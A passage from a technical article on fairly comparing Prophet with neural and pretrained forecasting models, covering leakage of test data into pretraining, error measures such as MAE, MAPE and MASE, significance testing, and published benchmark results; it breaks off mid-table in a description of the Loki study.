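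The second objection partly holds for the shop manager, who only has to choose a complete tool. For readers who want to draw conclusions about neural networks in general, Moretti and colleagues propose that each study include a short card listing the model's input length, scaling and covariates, and whether it is global, local or hybrid.

### Test data in the pretraining collection

Developers of pretrained models may have trained them on the test data. Prophet avoids this problem because an analyst fits it only to the history before each forecast origin. Meyer and colleagues checked 401 datasets against the training data of 22 pretrained models and found that only 6 percent appeared in none of it. A test of only two or three models has more datasets to choose from, but overlaps are hard to spot because the same data circulate under several names. For example, the Elecdemand dataset is part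 of Australian Electricity Demand with the values divided by 1,000.

Leakage can also be indirect. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a model trained on a German share index through the crash of 2020 can reproduce the shape of the crash when it forecasts an American index for the same months. Similarly, if a model is trained on other retailers' sales for December 2025, its forecasts for that month might reflect a snowstorm that nobody could have foreseen on 1 December.

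Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *TSFMAudit* that a very low error doesn't prove leakage, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast anyway. They briefly fine-tune a model on the suspect dataset and treat it as a sign of leakage if the error falls unusually fast while the weights hardly move, compared with models that never trained on the data. They also checked the developers' documentation for 137 datasets and found that Chronos had trained on 19 and the first version of Moirai on 132. The 137 include a collection published for pretraining, so a high count doesn't in itself indicate carelessness.

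The effect of leakage on scores seems to vary widely. Meyer and colleagues list cases in which it improved test scores by over 50 percent. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's performance on American rain gauges whose daily records are in its training files with its performance on nearby gauges whose records are not, over the same years. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges from its training data. Given the statistical uncertainty, training on those records could still have lowered its cross-entropy by at most 5 to 6 percent. Cross-entropy is a loss that is lower when the model gives the actual values a higher probability.

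Yang and colleagues then planted copies of series in a training set to see how many exposures it takes to produce a detectable effect. It took 8 to 80, depending on the model, except in Moirai, where even 320 had no detectable effect. They estimate that Chronos's original training covered each day of the rain records only about once. This would explain the small effect, but the effect could be larger for other models or datasets, especially when developers train on the same data many times. The rain-gauge study could also reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5 percent or more.

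Shchur and colleagues rely on self-reporting. Anyone who submits a pretrained model to *fev-bench* must state, for each task, whether its training data included any part of the dataset at the same frequency. If it did, they replace the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, which has no reported overlap. Dropping the task for that model alone would mean that models were scored on different tasks, and dropping it for all models would shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

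The substitution reduces a strong model's lead and can improve a weak model's result. Moirai-2.0 has reported overlap on 28 of the 100 tasks, so more than a quarter of its result comes from another model. As a check, Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks on which any other model had overlap, and the ranking of the remaining models stayed the same. The policy still depends on complete and honest records. It also permits training on hourly values of a series that the benchmark tests as daily totals, and doesn't address indirect leakage.

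Organisers can instead withhold the test data, as Kaggle competitions do. According to Shchur and colleagues, organisers must then limit submissions, and researchers cannot see which series their models fail on. Withholding the data also does not fully prevent indirect leakage, because the withheld period is usually in the past and related series may already be public. Once the organisers publish the data, later models can train on it.

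The strictest remedy is a live test, as in *EnergyBench*. *TS-Arena* (2025), from the same Paderborn group as Meyer and colleagues, describes a platform that runs such tests for electricity load, generation and prices. It releases the latest values at a fixed time each day, and participants must upload their forecasts before the next value appears, 15 minutes or an hour later. The platform scores the forecasts once the whole forecast period has passed.

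Scoring only future values excludes direct and indirect leakage but limits what the test can cover. The first challenges include only energy series, and participants receive 1,000 past values, or about 42 days of hourly data, so a forecast for Christmas cannot use data from the previous one. Forecasts one to three days ahead can be scored quickly on ordinary days, but testing on a second Christmas takes another year. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that also scores only future values, sets the input length separately for each dataset, which could allow longer histories.

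A tester without such a platform can use data recorded after the model's release. However, a change in accuracy between old and new data is not by itself evidence of leakage. Yang and colleagues found that Chronos forecast rainfall from June 2024 onwards more accurately than rainfall from 2010 to 2014, and that this difference was about twice the difference between gauges inside and outside its training data. The tester can run Prophet on both periods as a control. If a pretrained model's lead over Prophet shrinks sharply on the new data, leakage is a plausible explanation, though the series may also have changed in a way that favours Prophet.

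### A protocol for the shop

1. Before running any model, write down the horizon, the error measure and the holidays that matter.
2. Choose a test period that contains each of those holidays, with at least two earlier occurrences in the history. Keep a separate validation period before it, also with the holidays.
3. Give every model the same records up to each origin, and report the input length each one used.
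4. Tune every model on the validation period until its error stops falling. Report the number of trials and the time, and include an untuned Prophet and the seasonal naive forecast.
5. Train each network with at least five seeds and report the spread.
6. Forecast from the same origins for all models, half a horizon apart, and refit each model as often as the shop would.
7. Check each pretrained model's training list for the test data. If the list is incomplete, repeat the comparison on data from after the model's release.

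## Measuring forecast error and testing whether a difference is real

When the forecasts are in, the tester has to turn each model's errors into a score, and the choice of measure can decide which model wins. Let $y_t$ be the actual sales on day $t$, $\hat y_t$ the forecast and $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$ the error. Over $n$ days, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2}.$$

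MAE and RMSE are both in items sold, but RMSE squares the errors, which gives large ones more weight. Suppose one model is off by 20 items on each of 28 days in December. Another is off by only 10 on 27 of those days but, like Prophet in the earlier example, forecasts 200 sales for Christmas Day, when the shop is shut. The second model has a lower MAE (16.8 against 20) but almost twice the RMSE (39 against 20).

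### Which forecast each measure rewards

The future is uncertain, so a model that issues a single number has to pick one from a range of plausible outcomes. Suppose sales on the last Saturday before Christmas are equally likely to be 100, 200, 300, 400 or 1,000. Three forecasters all know this, and each has a different favourite number:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error | Expected percentage error |
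|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 374 | 53% |
| 300 (the median) | 220 | 332 | 69% |
| 400 (the mean) | 240 | 316 | 99% |

Each forecast scores best on one measure, although none uses more information than the others. The mean of the distribution minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the best forecast for percentage error is the median of a reweighted distribution, in which the probability of each outcome $y$ is multiplied by $1/y$. This gives small outcomes more weight, so the best forecast is usually lower than the ordinary median.

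A model trained on one loss can therefore score worse on another without being a worse forecaster. Prophet assumes normally distributed noise, so its fit is close to least squares and its forecasts estimate the mean. Many pretrained models output quantiles, and testers often use the median as the forecast. Vasulkar and colleagues did this with TimesFM-3, although they chose its settings by RMSE, which favors forecasts of the mean. If sales are skewed by occasional very busy days, scoring by MAE gives median forecasts an advantage over Prophet's.

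In a simulation by Gneiting, the ranking of two forecasters depended on the error measure. He generated 100,000 values of a very volatile asset. A "statistician", who knew the process that generated them, always forecast the true mean for the next day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and a percentage error about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. A forecaster who had the statistician's knowledge but forecast the median instead of the mean had an absolute error of 0.86.

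The simulated values were extremely skewed, more so than ordinary sales. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of error measures, cites work by Koutsandreas and colleagues in which the same methods came out best on most measures once the sample was large. In the same work, training on one measure and scoring on another made little difference. The choice of measure matters most when models perform similarly, as in the university building, where boosted trees had a lower RMSE than TimesFM without covariates but a higher MAE.

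The shop manager can choose the measure based on the decision she has to make. If she wants to know how many items the shop will sell over the whole month, she needs means, because the means of the 28 days add up to the mean of the total, and medians generally do not add up this way.

### Percentage errors and closed days

The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by that day's actual sales:

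$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|e_t|}{y_t}.$$

Taylor and Letham prefer MAPE because it is easy to interpret, and they used it to compare Prophet with older methods. However, it distorts the scores on holidays. If a small shop sells 20 items on a holiday with short opening hours and 300 on an ordinary day, an error of 30 items is 150 percent on the holiday and 10 percent on the ordinary day. If the forecast is off by 30 every day of a 30-day month with one such holiday, MAPE is 14.7 percent, and the holiday accounts for about a third of it. On very busy days, MAPE makes large errors look small. A forecast that misses Black Friday's 1,500 sales by 300 is off by only 20 percent.

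MAPE also encourages low forecasts, because the error of a nonnegative forecast can't exceed 100 percent when it is too low but has no limit when it is too high.

On a closed day, MAPE divides by zero. Some software leaves these days out, according to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, so Prophet's 200 imaginary sales on Christmas Day would cost it nothing. The symmetric version, sMAPE, puts the forecast in the denominator as well:

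$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|e_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}.$$

When actual sales are zero, sMAPE gives any nonzero forecast the maximum score of 200 percent, so a forecast of one item for Christmas Day gets the same penalty as a forecast of 600. If the forecast is also zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the tester has to decide what score to give a perfect forecast. sMAPE is also not symmetric, because it penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. With actual sales of 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67 percent and a forecast of 150 scores 40 percent.

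The weighted absolute percentage error avoids most of these problems by adding up before it divides:

$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum_t |e_t|}{\sum_t |y_t|}.$$

WAPE gives an error of 30 the same weight on every day, and closed days don't prevent its calculation unless the shop is closed for the entire test. For a single series, WAPE is the MAE divided by average sales, so it ranks models exactly as MAE does and is also minimized by forecasting the median.

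With several series, averaging the WAPE of each series can give a very different result from pooling the errors and sales before dividing. Suppose a large shop sells 10,000 items with a total error of 1,000, and a kiosk sells 100 with a total error of 50. Their WAPEs are 10 and 50 percent, which average 30 percent, but the pooled WAPE is 10.4 percent. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a sales forecasting system for medicines, recommends reporting both, since the average describes a typical series and the pooled figure describes the total volume.

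### Scaling by the seasonal naive error

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares errors across series of different sizes without dividing by the sales of the day. For one series with $T$ past days and a seasonal cycle of $m$ days,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{a}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-m}|.$$

With daily data and $m=7$, $a$ is the average absolute difference between the shop's sales on a given day and its sales a week earlier, calculated over its history. If $a$ is 60 items and a model's MAE is 45, its MASE is 0.75. Closed days cause no problem for MASE unless sales so rarely change from week to week that $a$ is close to zero.

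A model can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the seasonal naive forecast on the test days. The denominator measures errors one week ahead on past data, while the shop forecasts up to four weeks ahead, perhaps into a more difficult month. The seasonal naive forecast could easily have a MASE above 1 too, so the tester should score it on the same days. Shchur and colleagues also warn that a change in pandas, a widely used data library, can alter the cycle length that software infers, which gives the same forecasts a different MASE.

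### Quantiles and intervals

An order for stock often calls for more than the median. If a lost sale costs nine times as much as an unsold item, the manager should order the 0.9 quantile, the amount that demand has a 90 percent chance of not exceeding. The quantile loss for level $q$ is

$$\rho_q(y,\hat y) = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if the forecast is too low},\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if it is too high}.\end{cases}$$

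At $q = 0.9$, the loss is 18 for a forecast that is 10 too low and 2 for one that is 10 too high. Forecasting the true 0.9 quantile minimises the average loss. At $q = 0.5$, the loss is the absolute error.

Shchur and colleagues score probabilistic forecasts by the scaled quantile loss (SQL), which adds up the losses for the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and divides by the same $a$ as MASE:

$$\text{SQL} = \frac{1}{a\,n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ \sum_{q\in\{0.1,\dots,0.9\}}\rho_q\big(y_t,\hat y_t^{(q)}\big).$$

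Two quantiles also form a prediction interval. The range from the 0.1 to the 0.9 quantile should contain the actual value on 80 percent of days, and its coverage is the share of days on which it does. Coverage alone is easy to achieve with very wide intervals. The interval score, which Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, uses to compare forecasters, charges for width as well. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss a share $\alpha$ of outcomes, it is

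$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0).$$

An 80 percent interval from 500 to 700 scores 200 if the shop sells 650 items. If it sells 730, the interval misses by 30 and the score is 200 + 10 × 30 = 500.

Good overall coverage can hide failures on holidays. A 95 percent interval may miss about 18 days a year, and all the public holidays could be among them. This is a risk with Prophet because its default intervals leave out the uncertainty in its holiday coefficients. The tester should therefore report holiday coverage separately.

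### Why R² can turn negative on quiet days

Some studies report $R^2$, which compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant forecast equal to the average of the test values:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_t e_t^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}.$$

A perfect model has an $R^2$ of 1, and a model with larger squared errors than a constant forecast of the mean has an $R^2$ below zero. The denominator of $R^2$ is the constant forecast's total squared error, which depends only on how much the actual values vary. In a closed building, electricity use is low and fairly flat, so the constant forecast does well and even modest errors can push a model's $R^2$ below zero.

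In one of Vasulkar and colleagues' tests, covering more than 18 months, TimesFM-3 had an $R^2$ of 0.910 on workdays and −0.086 on holidays, although its mean absolute errors were almost the same, at 16.86 and 17.89 kWh. $R^2$ fell partly because the model made a few larger errors on holidays, which raised its RMSE from 23.8 to 35.0 kWh. It also fell because hourly electricity use varied less on holidays, with a standard deviation of about 34 kWh, compared with 79 on workdays. Even if the RMSE had stayed at 23.8, this smaller variation would have lowered $R^2$ to about 0.5. $R^2$ also compares the model unfairly with a constant forecast equal to the average of the test values, which nobody knows in advance. MAE and RMSE are much easier to interpret within a group of days when use varies little.

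### Separate scores for holidays

An overall average is a poor measure of holiday accuracy because there are so few holidays. Suppose a model has an average error of 40 items on 357 ordinary days and 200 on eight public holidays, for an MAE of 43.5. Halving the holiday error would lower the MAE to 41.3, but reducing the ordinary-day error from 40 to 37 would lower it further, to 40.6.

The tester should therefore report separate scores for holidays, for the days around them and for ordinary days. The days around holidays matter because they include the pre-Christmas rush and the carry-over from a closure. This group might include the seven days before Christmas and the three after it, with shorter windows for other holidays. The tester also needs a rule for days that belong to two groups. Vasulkar and colleagues, for instance, count a holiday that falls on a weekend as a holiday.

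Evaluators should define the groups from the calendar before running any model. Selecting the days when sales turned out to be extreme favours models that forecast extremes too often, because their false alarms fall on days outside the group.

Each score should come with the number of days and distinct holidays it covers. "Holiday MAE over 24 days" could describe 24 different holidays or two Christmases with a 12-day window. With so few observations, the tester can list each error. It also helps to report the average signed error (forecast minus actual) separately for each holiday, because if a model forecasts 200 too many sales on Christmas Day and 200 too few on Christmas Eve, the two errors cancel in a combined figure.

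Another approach is to give holidays more weight in a single score. In a Kaggle competition on Walmart's store sales, errors in holiday weeks had a weight of 5 and all others a weight of 1. With four holiday weeks in a year, this raises their share of the total weight from 8 to 29 percent. A weighted score makes sense if the weight reflects what errors cost the business, but readers still can't use it to tell where a model went wrong.

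### Averaging across datasets

Benchmarks with many datasets need a further step, since an error of 45 items cannot be averaged with one of 18 kWh. Let $E_{rj}$ be the error of model $j$ on task $r$, for example its MASE, with $R$ tasks in all. The win rate of model $j$ against model $k$ is the share of tasks on which $j$ has the lower error, with ties counting as half:

$$W_{jk} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(\mathbf 1(E_{rj}<E_{rk}) + \tfrac12\,\mathbf 1(E_{rj}=E_{rk})\Big).$$

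A model's average win rate is the mean of $W_{jk}$ over all the other models in the benchmark, so it depends on which models are included. Adding several weak models raises the average win rates of the strong ones.

The skill score measures how much a model reduces the error of a fixed baseline $\beta$, usually the seasonal naive forecast. It is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios:

$$S_j = 1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)^{1/R}.$$

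Suppose a model has half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, their geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.5\times 2}=1$, and the skill score is zero. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, so by that measure the model looks 25 percent worse than the baseline. But if the two swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the arithmetic mean is still 1.25, so the baseline also looks 25 percent worse than the model. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1 in both cases.

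Win rate and skill score can rank the same two models differently. If a model has 1 percent less error than the baseline on nine tasks and three times the baseline's error on the tenth, its win rate against the baseline is 90 percent but its skill score is −11 percent. On *fev-bench*, a package of boosted trees has a higher skill score than an ensemble of statistical models but a lower average win rate.

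The geometric mean also has a weakness, because one ratio close to zero can outweigh many bad results. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, but this only partly helps. A model with a ratio of 0.01 on one of ten tasks and 50 percent more error than the baseline on the other nine still has a skill score of 9 percent. They also replace a failed run with the seasonal naive result, so failing to produce a forecast lowers a model's score less than producing one that is worse than seasonal naive.

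### The Diebold–Mariano test

A lower average error may be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual check for two forecasters, works on the difference between their losses. Let $d_t$ be Prophet's loss minus the network's for forecast $t$, where the loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or any other measure. If the two are equally accurate, $d_t$ averages zero in the long run. With $n$ forecasts and an observed average of $\bar d$, the statistic is

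$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2/n}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. The sum runs to $h-1$ because a forecast $h$ steps ahead overlaps with the $h-1$ forecasts after it. If the forecasters were equally accurate, the test statistic would fall beyond ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

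The shop's 27 forecast origins are 14 days apart, and each 28-day forecast's loss is averaged into one number. Each forecast shares half its days with the next, so $h$ is 2 in steps of 14 days. Suppose the network's MAE is lower by 6 items on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 12. If the differences were independent, DM would be 6/(12/√27) = 2.6, which is significant. If successive differences instead have a correlation of 0.5, $\hat\sigma^2$ doubles and DM drops to 1.84, which is no longer significant.

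With few forecasts the test still rejects too easily. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, applies a common correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which multiplies DM by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}.$$

This factor is 0.94 for the shop and 0.54 for a test with daily origins over 60 days and $h=28$. Researchers usually compare the result with Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, as in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026). When $n$ is small, this makes the critical value slightly higher than 1.96.

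The test also assumes that the correlation between differences fades quickly. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test loses power as this correlation gets stronger and, beyond some point, finds differences in accuracy that do not exist. This is a particular risk with naive baselines, which can be wrong in the same direction for months. In the paper's example, a constant forecast of 2 percent for euro-area inflation was less accurate at short horizons than a simple statistical model, but the test could not reject equal accuracy. It can therefore be harder to show a significant improvement over a poor baseline than over a good one.

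Rare events cause a separate problem. Coelho studies intervals and extreme quantiles, where the scores of two forecasters differ by an amount known in advance except on days when the outcome falls outside a forecast. The effective sample size is therefore the number of those days. A 250-day test of a 97.5 percent quantile has about six such days, and with so few, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster. In Coelho's data on seven stock indices, 18.4 percent of the significant results favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 percent of those favouring the more cautious one.

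Coelho does not discuss holidays, but comparing a model with and without its holiday table has much the same structure. The two versions make nearly identical forecasts on ordinary days, so only the holidays provide evidence of whether the table helps. Suppose the version with the table is better by the same amount on four holidays and ties on the other 361 days. The DM statistic is then about 2.0, just past the significance threshold, regardless of the size of the improvement. But if a coin toss decided which version did better on each holiday, the same version would win all four one time in eight.

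### Resampling days or tasks

A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between two models' errors by repeatedly resampling the test results. Vasulkar and colleagues computed each model's MAE for each of 57 test days and took the difference between two models on the same day. They then drew 57 days at random, allowing repeats, and averaged the differences, repeating this 10,000 times. The range of the middle 95 percent of those averages is the 95 percent interval. If it contains zero, the results do not establish which model is better, though they also do not show that the two are equal.

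Drawing whole days keeps each day's 24 hourly errors together, which accounts for their correlation. The method still treats successive days as independent, as Vasulkar and colleagues acknowledge. Drawing whole weeks would be safer if a model's errors persist for several days, but 57 days contain only eight full weeks.

The bootstrap can't make up for missing holidays either. If a 365-day test contains one Christmas Day, about 37 percent of the samples leave it out and 26 percent include it more than once. The interval reflects how much the average depends on that one day, but not how the models would have done on a different Christmas.

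Shchur and colleagues resample tasks instead of days, drawing 100 tasks with repeats from *fev-bench* 1,000 times and recomputing the win rate and skill score for each pair of models. If the resulting interval for a win rate lies entirely above 50 percent, the model would probably still lead on a different selection of similar tasks. But the error on each task stays fixed, so the interval doesn't account for luck within a task, such as a network's random seed or a single test window that happened to suit one model.

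### Many models, many tests

Each test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false positive when the models are equally accurate. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 percent. Comparing ten networks with Prophet on three groups of days requires 30 tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must reach the 0.25 percent level, which requires a DM statistic beyond about ±3.0 instead of ±1.96. This controls false alarms but misses many real differences, especially when the tests overlap. To compare many models on many datasets, researchers often use the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, a follow-up such as the Nemenyi test identifies which pairs differ. Shchur and colleagues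 think Nemenyi tests are often too conservative and prefer intervals because they also show the size of a difference. The simplest protection is to name one main comparison before testing, such as the best network against tuned Prophet on holidays, and to treat the others as exploratory.

### Five hundred shops on one Christmas

Data from many shops can't fully make up for a shortage of holidays, because the shops' forecast errors on the same holiday are not independent. A single Christmas gives a chain with 500 shops 500 errors for each model. But if snow keeps customers at home, sales fall short across the chain, and the model with the lower forecasts is more accurate in most shops.

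Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, develop tests for this situation. They split each loss difference into three parts: a lasting part, the effect of shocks common to all the series, and a local remainder. Adding shops averages out only the local remainder, as it does when estimating the Christmas effect.

Suppose the network's error is lower by 8 items on average over 500 shops on one Christmas. The shock common to all shops has a standard deviation of 10 items, and the part specific to each shop has one of 40. Treating the shops as independent gives a standard error of 1.8, so the advantage appears to be more than four standard errors. The correct standard error is $\sqrt{10^2+40^2/500}$, or 10.2, which makes the advantage less than one standard error. The 500 shops contain about as much information as 16 independent ones.

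Akgun and colleagues found strong dependence of this kind when they compared OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. Their tests can allow for it because the data cover many years. With only one Christmas, a tester can't estimate the size of the common shocks, because a single shock looks the same as a lasting difference between the models. Data from the 500 shops can therefore be convincing evidence that the network did better at Christmas 2026, but not that it will do better at the next one.

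The tester should therefore average over the shops first and treat each date as one observation. In a bootstrap, this means drawing whole holidays with all their shops together. Two Christmases then give only two observations, too few for a test to be much use. Reporting both results, along with those for Easter and the other holidays, is more informative because readers can see whether the same model won each time.

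## Prophet against neural networks trained on the same data

Few published comparisons of Prophet with neural networks meet the standards set out above. The early ones are now mostly of historical interest, but one is the source of the claim that a neural successor to Prophet improved accuracy by 55 to 92 percent. The fullest comparison appeared in November 2026 and covered 19 models, including Prophet, on five datasets.

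### Early tests, 2017 and 2021

The test in Prophet's own paper included no neural network. Taylor and Letham forecast a single Facebook series from nine dates, and Prophet had a lower percentage error than four automatic methods, including an ARIMA model without seasonal covariates. They plotted errors for horizons of up to 180 days. The dates were a quarter apart, so consecutive forecasts at the longest horizon overlapped by about half and provide less information than nine independent forecasts would. Their plot of the fitted model shows a trend, a weekly cycle and a yearly cycle. Prophet seems to have handled the dip around Christmas with its smooth yearly cycle alone, so the test provides no evidence about the holiday table.

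In 2021 Meta and its university partners compared Prophet with NeuralProphet on 16 real series, ranging from monthly airline passengers to wind power measured every minute. They included Prophet's four demonstration series to avoid favouring their own model. They tuned neither program and supplied no holidays or other covariates. Each series had five overlapping test periods, each a tenth of the series' length. The table gives the average MASE, and "lags" is the number of past values that NeuralProphet received.

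| Model | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 15 steps | 60 steps | Whole test period at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | – | – | – | – | 8.54 |
| NeuralProphet, no lags | – | – | – | – | 8.49 |
| NeuralProphet, 30 lags | 0.62 | 0.99 | 2.07 | – | – |
| NeuralProphet, 120 lags | 0.62 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 3.77 | – |

The claimed gain of 55 to 92 percent comes from comparing NeuralProphet's short forecasts with Prophet's single long one. NeuralProphet's MASE values of 0.62 and 3.77 are about 93 and 56 percent below Prophet's 8.54. But Prophet had to forecast the whole test period at once, about 290 days for the daily Peyton Manning page views, while NeuralProphet received each new value before making its next forecast. MASE in this test divides the forecast error by the error of repeating the last value one step ahead, so that naive method would score about 1, which is 88 percent below Prophet's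 score.

The two programs performed practically equally when both forecast the whole test period without using recent values. A fair test of the autoregression would have required refitting Prophet as new data arrived and scoring both programs at the same forecast horizon.

The benefit of recent values also depended on the kind of series. On energy data, NeuralProphet with 120 lags had an error of 3.78 at 60 steps, against 11.13 for Prophet over the whole test period. On series of human activity, such as births and page views, Prophet's long forecast had an error of 1.11. NeuralProphet's 60-step forecast had an error of 1.38, even though the task was easier and the average left out the monthly series. Adding hidden layers lowered NeuralProphet's error to 1.05. Meta's explanation for the difference between the two kinds of series is that human activity has strong cycles and recent values quickly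 lose their influence. A shop's sales probably behave more like page views than like wind power.

Holidays appeared only in a separate experiment with artificial data. Each series contained 25 occurrences of an event in 6,000 days, and both programs recovered its effect almost perfectly. This is expected, because they model events in the same way and 25 examples are plenty.

### Competitions with holidays and prices

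Forecasting competitions provide better evidence about neural networks with covariates, but none about Prophet. The Rossmann competition took place in 2015, before Prophet's release. According to *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, the winner averaged many models built with XGBoost, a package for boosted trees. The models' inputs included the number of days until, into and after each holiday or promotion, and average sales by weekday and promotion status. A separate regression adjusted for the trend, which trees cannot extrapolate.

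The winner's error was 74 percent lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, and the 50th-placed entry's was 71 percent lower. The seasonal naive forecast is a weak benchmark here because it ignores promotions. The winner's error was only 31 percent lower than that of a simple rule that accounts for them by predicting the median of past sales for the same shop, weekday, year and promotion status.

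A neural network, described in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (Guo and Berkhahn, 2016), came third. It learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each category, such as a shop or a weekday, and gives similar categories similar embeddings. It took no past sales as input and, like Prophet, forecast from the calendar and the schedule of events. But one network served all 1,115 shops, and the effect of a promotion could vary with the weekday or the shop. Guo and Berkhahn also found that using the embeddings as inputs considerably improved other machine-learning methods.

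The best entry built on conventional time series models came 26th. It used ARIMA and exponential smoothing, then trained boosted trees on their errors to add the effects of events. The winner beat it by 11 percent.

Conventional methods had done much better a year earlier, in the competition on Walmart's weekly store sales. All of the top eight contestants shifted the data so that holidays fell in the same week each year, which let an ordinary seasonal model capture them. The winner also pooled seasonal and holiday patterns across stores for each department before applying methods such as exponential smoothing. The third-place entry used little more than a weighted average of the two closest weeks from the previous year, adjusted for growth and warm days, and was only 4 percent worse than the best. Pooling across stores and aligning holidays can help even without a neural network.

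Contestants in the 2020 M5 competition forecast 28 days of daily Walmart sales. They received prices, calendar events and the days on which customers could spend food-assistance benefits. An average of LightGBM models won. The runner-up used N-BEATS to adjust LightGBM forecasts, and the third-placed team averaged many recurrent neural networks. In both competitions, boosted trees finished first and a purely neural entry finished third. The rankings reflect each team's choice of inputs and tuning as well as its model.

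### A 2026 study without a neural network

In January 2026, Shapiro and Panvelwala compared Prophet with several ARIMA models and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used two daily series, a retailer's total sales from 2013 to 2017 and Tesla's share price from 2015 to 2024, and tested the models on the last year of each. The errors are on a logarithmic scale.

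| RMSE | Retail sales | Tesla share price |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 0.1211 | 0.0980 |
| ARIMA, automatic | 0.2741 | 0.0642 |
| ARIMA, weekly cycle | 0.3118 | – |
| Random forest | 0.2690 | 0.0751 |

Prophet had less than half the error of any rival on the retail series and the highest error on the share price. This fits its design, since a share price has no dependable weekly or yearly cycle for it to model, and the latest value is the best predictor of the next. But the retail comparison favoured Prophet, because the forecasts ran for up to a year and no ARIMA model had a yearly cycle. Shapiro and Panvelwala also kept the random forest deliberately simple.

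The study reports that all these differences are statistically significant, with Diebold–Mariano statistics up to 15.8. However, the published code runs the test as if every forecast were one step ahead, which removes the correction for correlated errors. All the errors on each series also come from a single forecast origin.

The data also contain oddities. The Tesla series has 2,609 prices, exactly the number of weekdays in those ten years, although the stock exchange closes for several holidays a year. Its last price is from 31 December 2024, but the paper gives 15 December as the download date. In the retail data, the total units sold on the quietest day are 316.51, not a whole number. These may be reporting errors, or the series may not be the original records. Simulated sales with a smooth trend and fixed cycles would suit Prophet particularly well, so the study is weak evidence for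 Prophet's accuracy on real shops.

### How Loki models an event

The most detailed comparison comes from Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at the ride-hailing company DiDi. They built it to test their own model, Loki, short for "Lift Out, Kick In". Loki treats each value as an ordinary level multiplied by the effect of events:

$$y_t = y_t^0\,\exp(S_t).$$

Here $y_t^0$ is what sales would have been without the event and $S_t$ is the event response. If Black Friday doubles sales from 750 to 1,500, then $S_t$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A forecast takes three steps:

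1. Loki divides each past value by $\exp(S_t)$, so the 1,500 in the history becomes 750 again.
2. A small neural network, the main network, forecasts the ordinary level from this adjusted history.
3. Loki multiplies the forecast by $\exp(S_t)$ for the events in the horizon. If the network forecasts 800 for next year's Black Friday, the result is 1,600.

The same function produces $S_t$ in the first and third steps. For a one-day event on day $t_0$ and a shop $i$, it has roughly the form

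$$S_{i,t} = a_i\sum_j W_j\,\beta_j(t-t_0).$$

The $\beta_j$ are fixed shapes: a spike on the day of the event, tails that build up before it and tails that fade after it. With daily data, seven shapes cover the 15 days from a week before the event to a week after. Prophet would need a separate coefficient for each of those days in every shop. Loki learns the weights $W_j$ for each type of event from all the shops, and $a_i$ makes the response stronger or weaker in shop $i$. For longer events, the response also depends on how far the event has progressed.

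Loki's event multiplier can never be zero, so it cannot by itself reduce a positive forecast to zero for a day when the shop is closed. Loki's main network receives the shop's opening days as a separate input.

### Five datasets and nineteen models

Zhu and colleagues tested Loki and 18 other models on the following data. "Input" is the length of history each model received for a forecast.

| Dataset | Series | Input | Horizon | Test origins |
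|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-Hailing, half-hourly | 200 units, 9 measures each | 28 days | 7 days | 178 |
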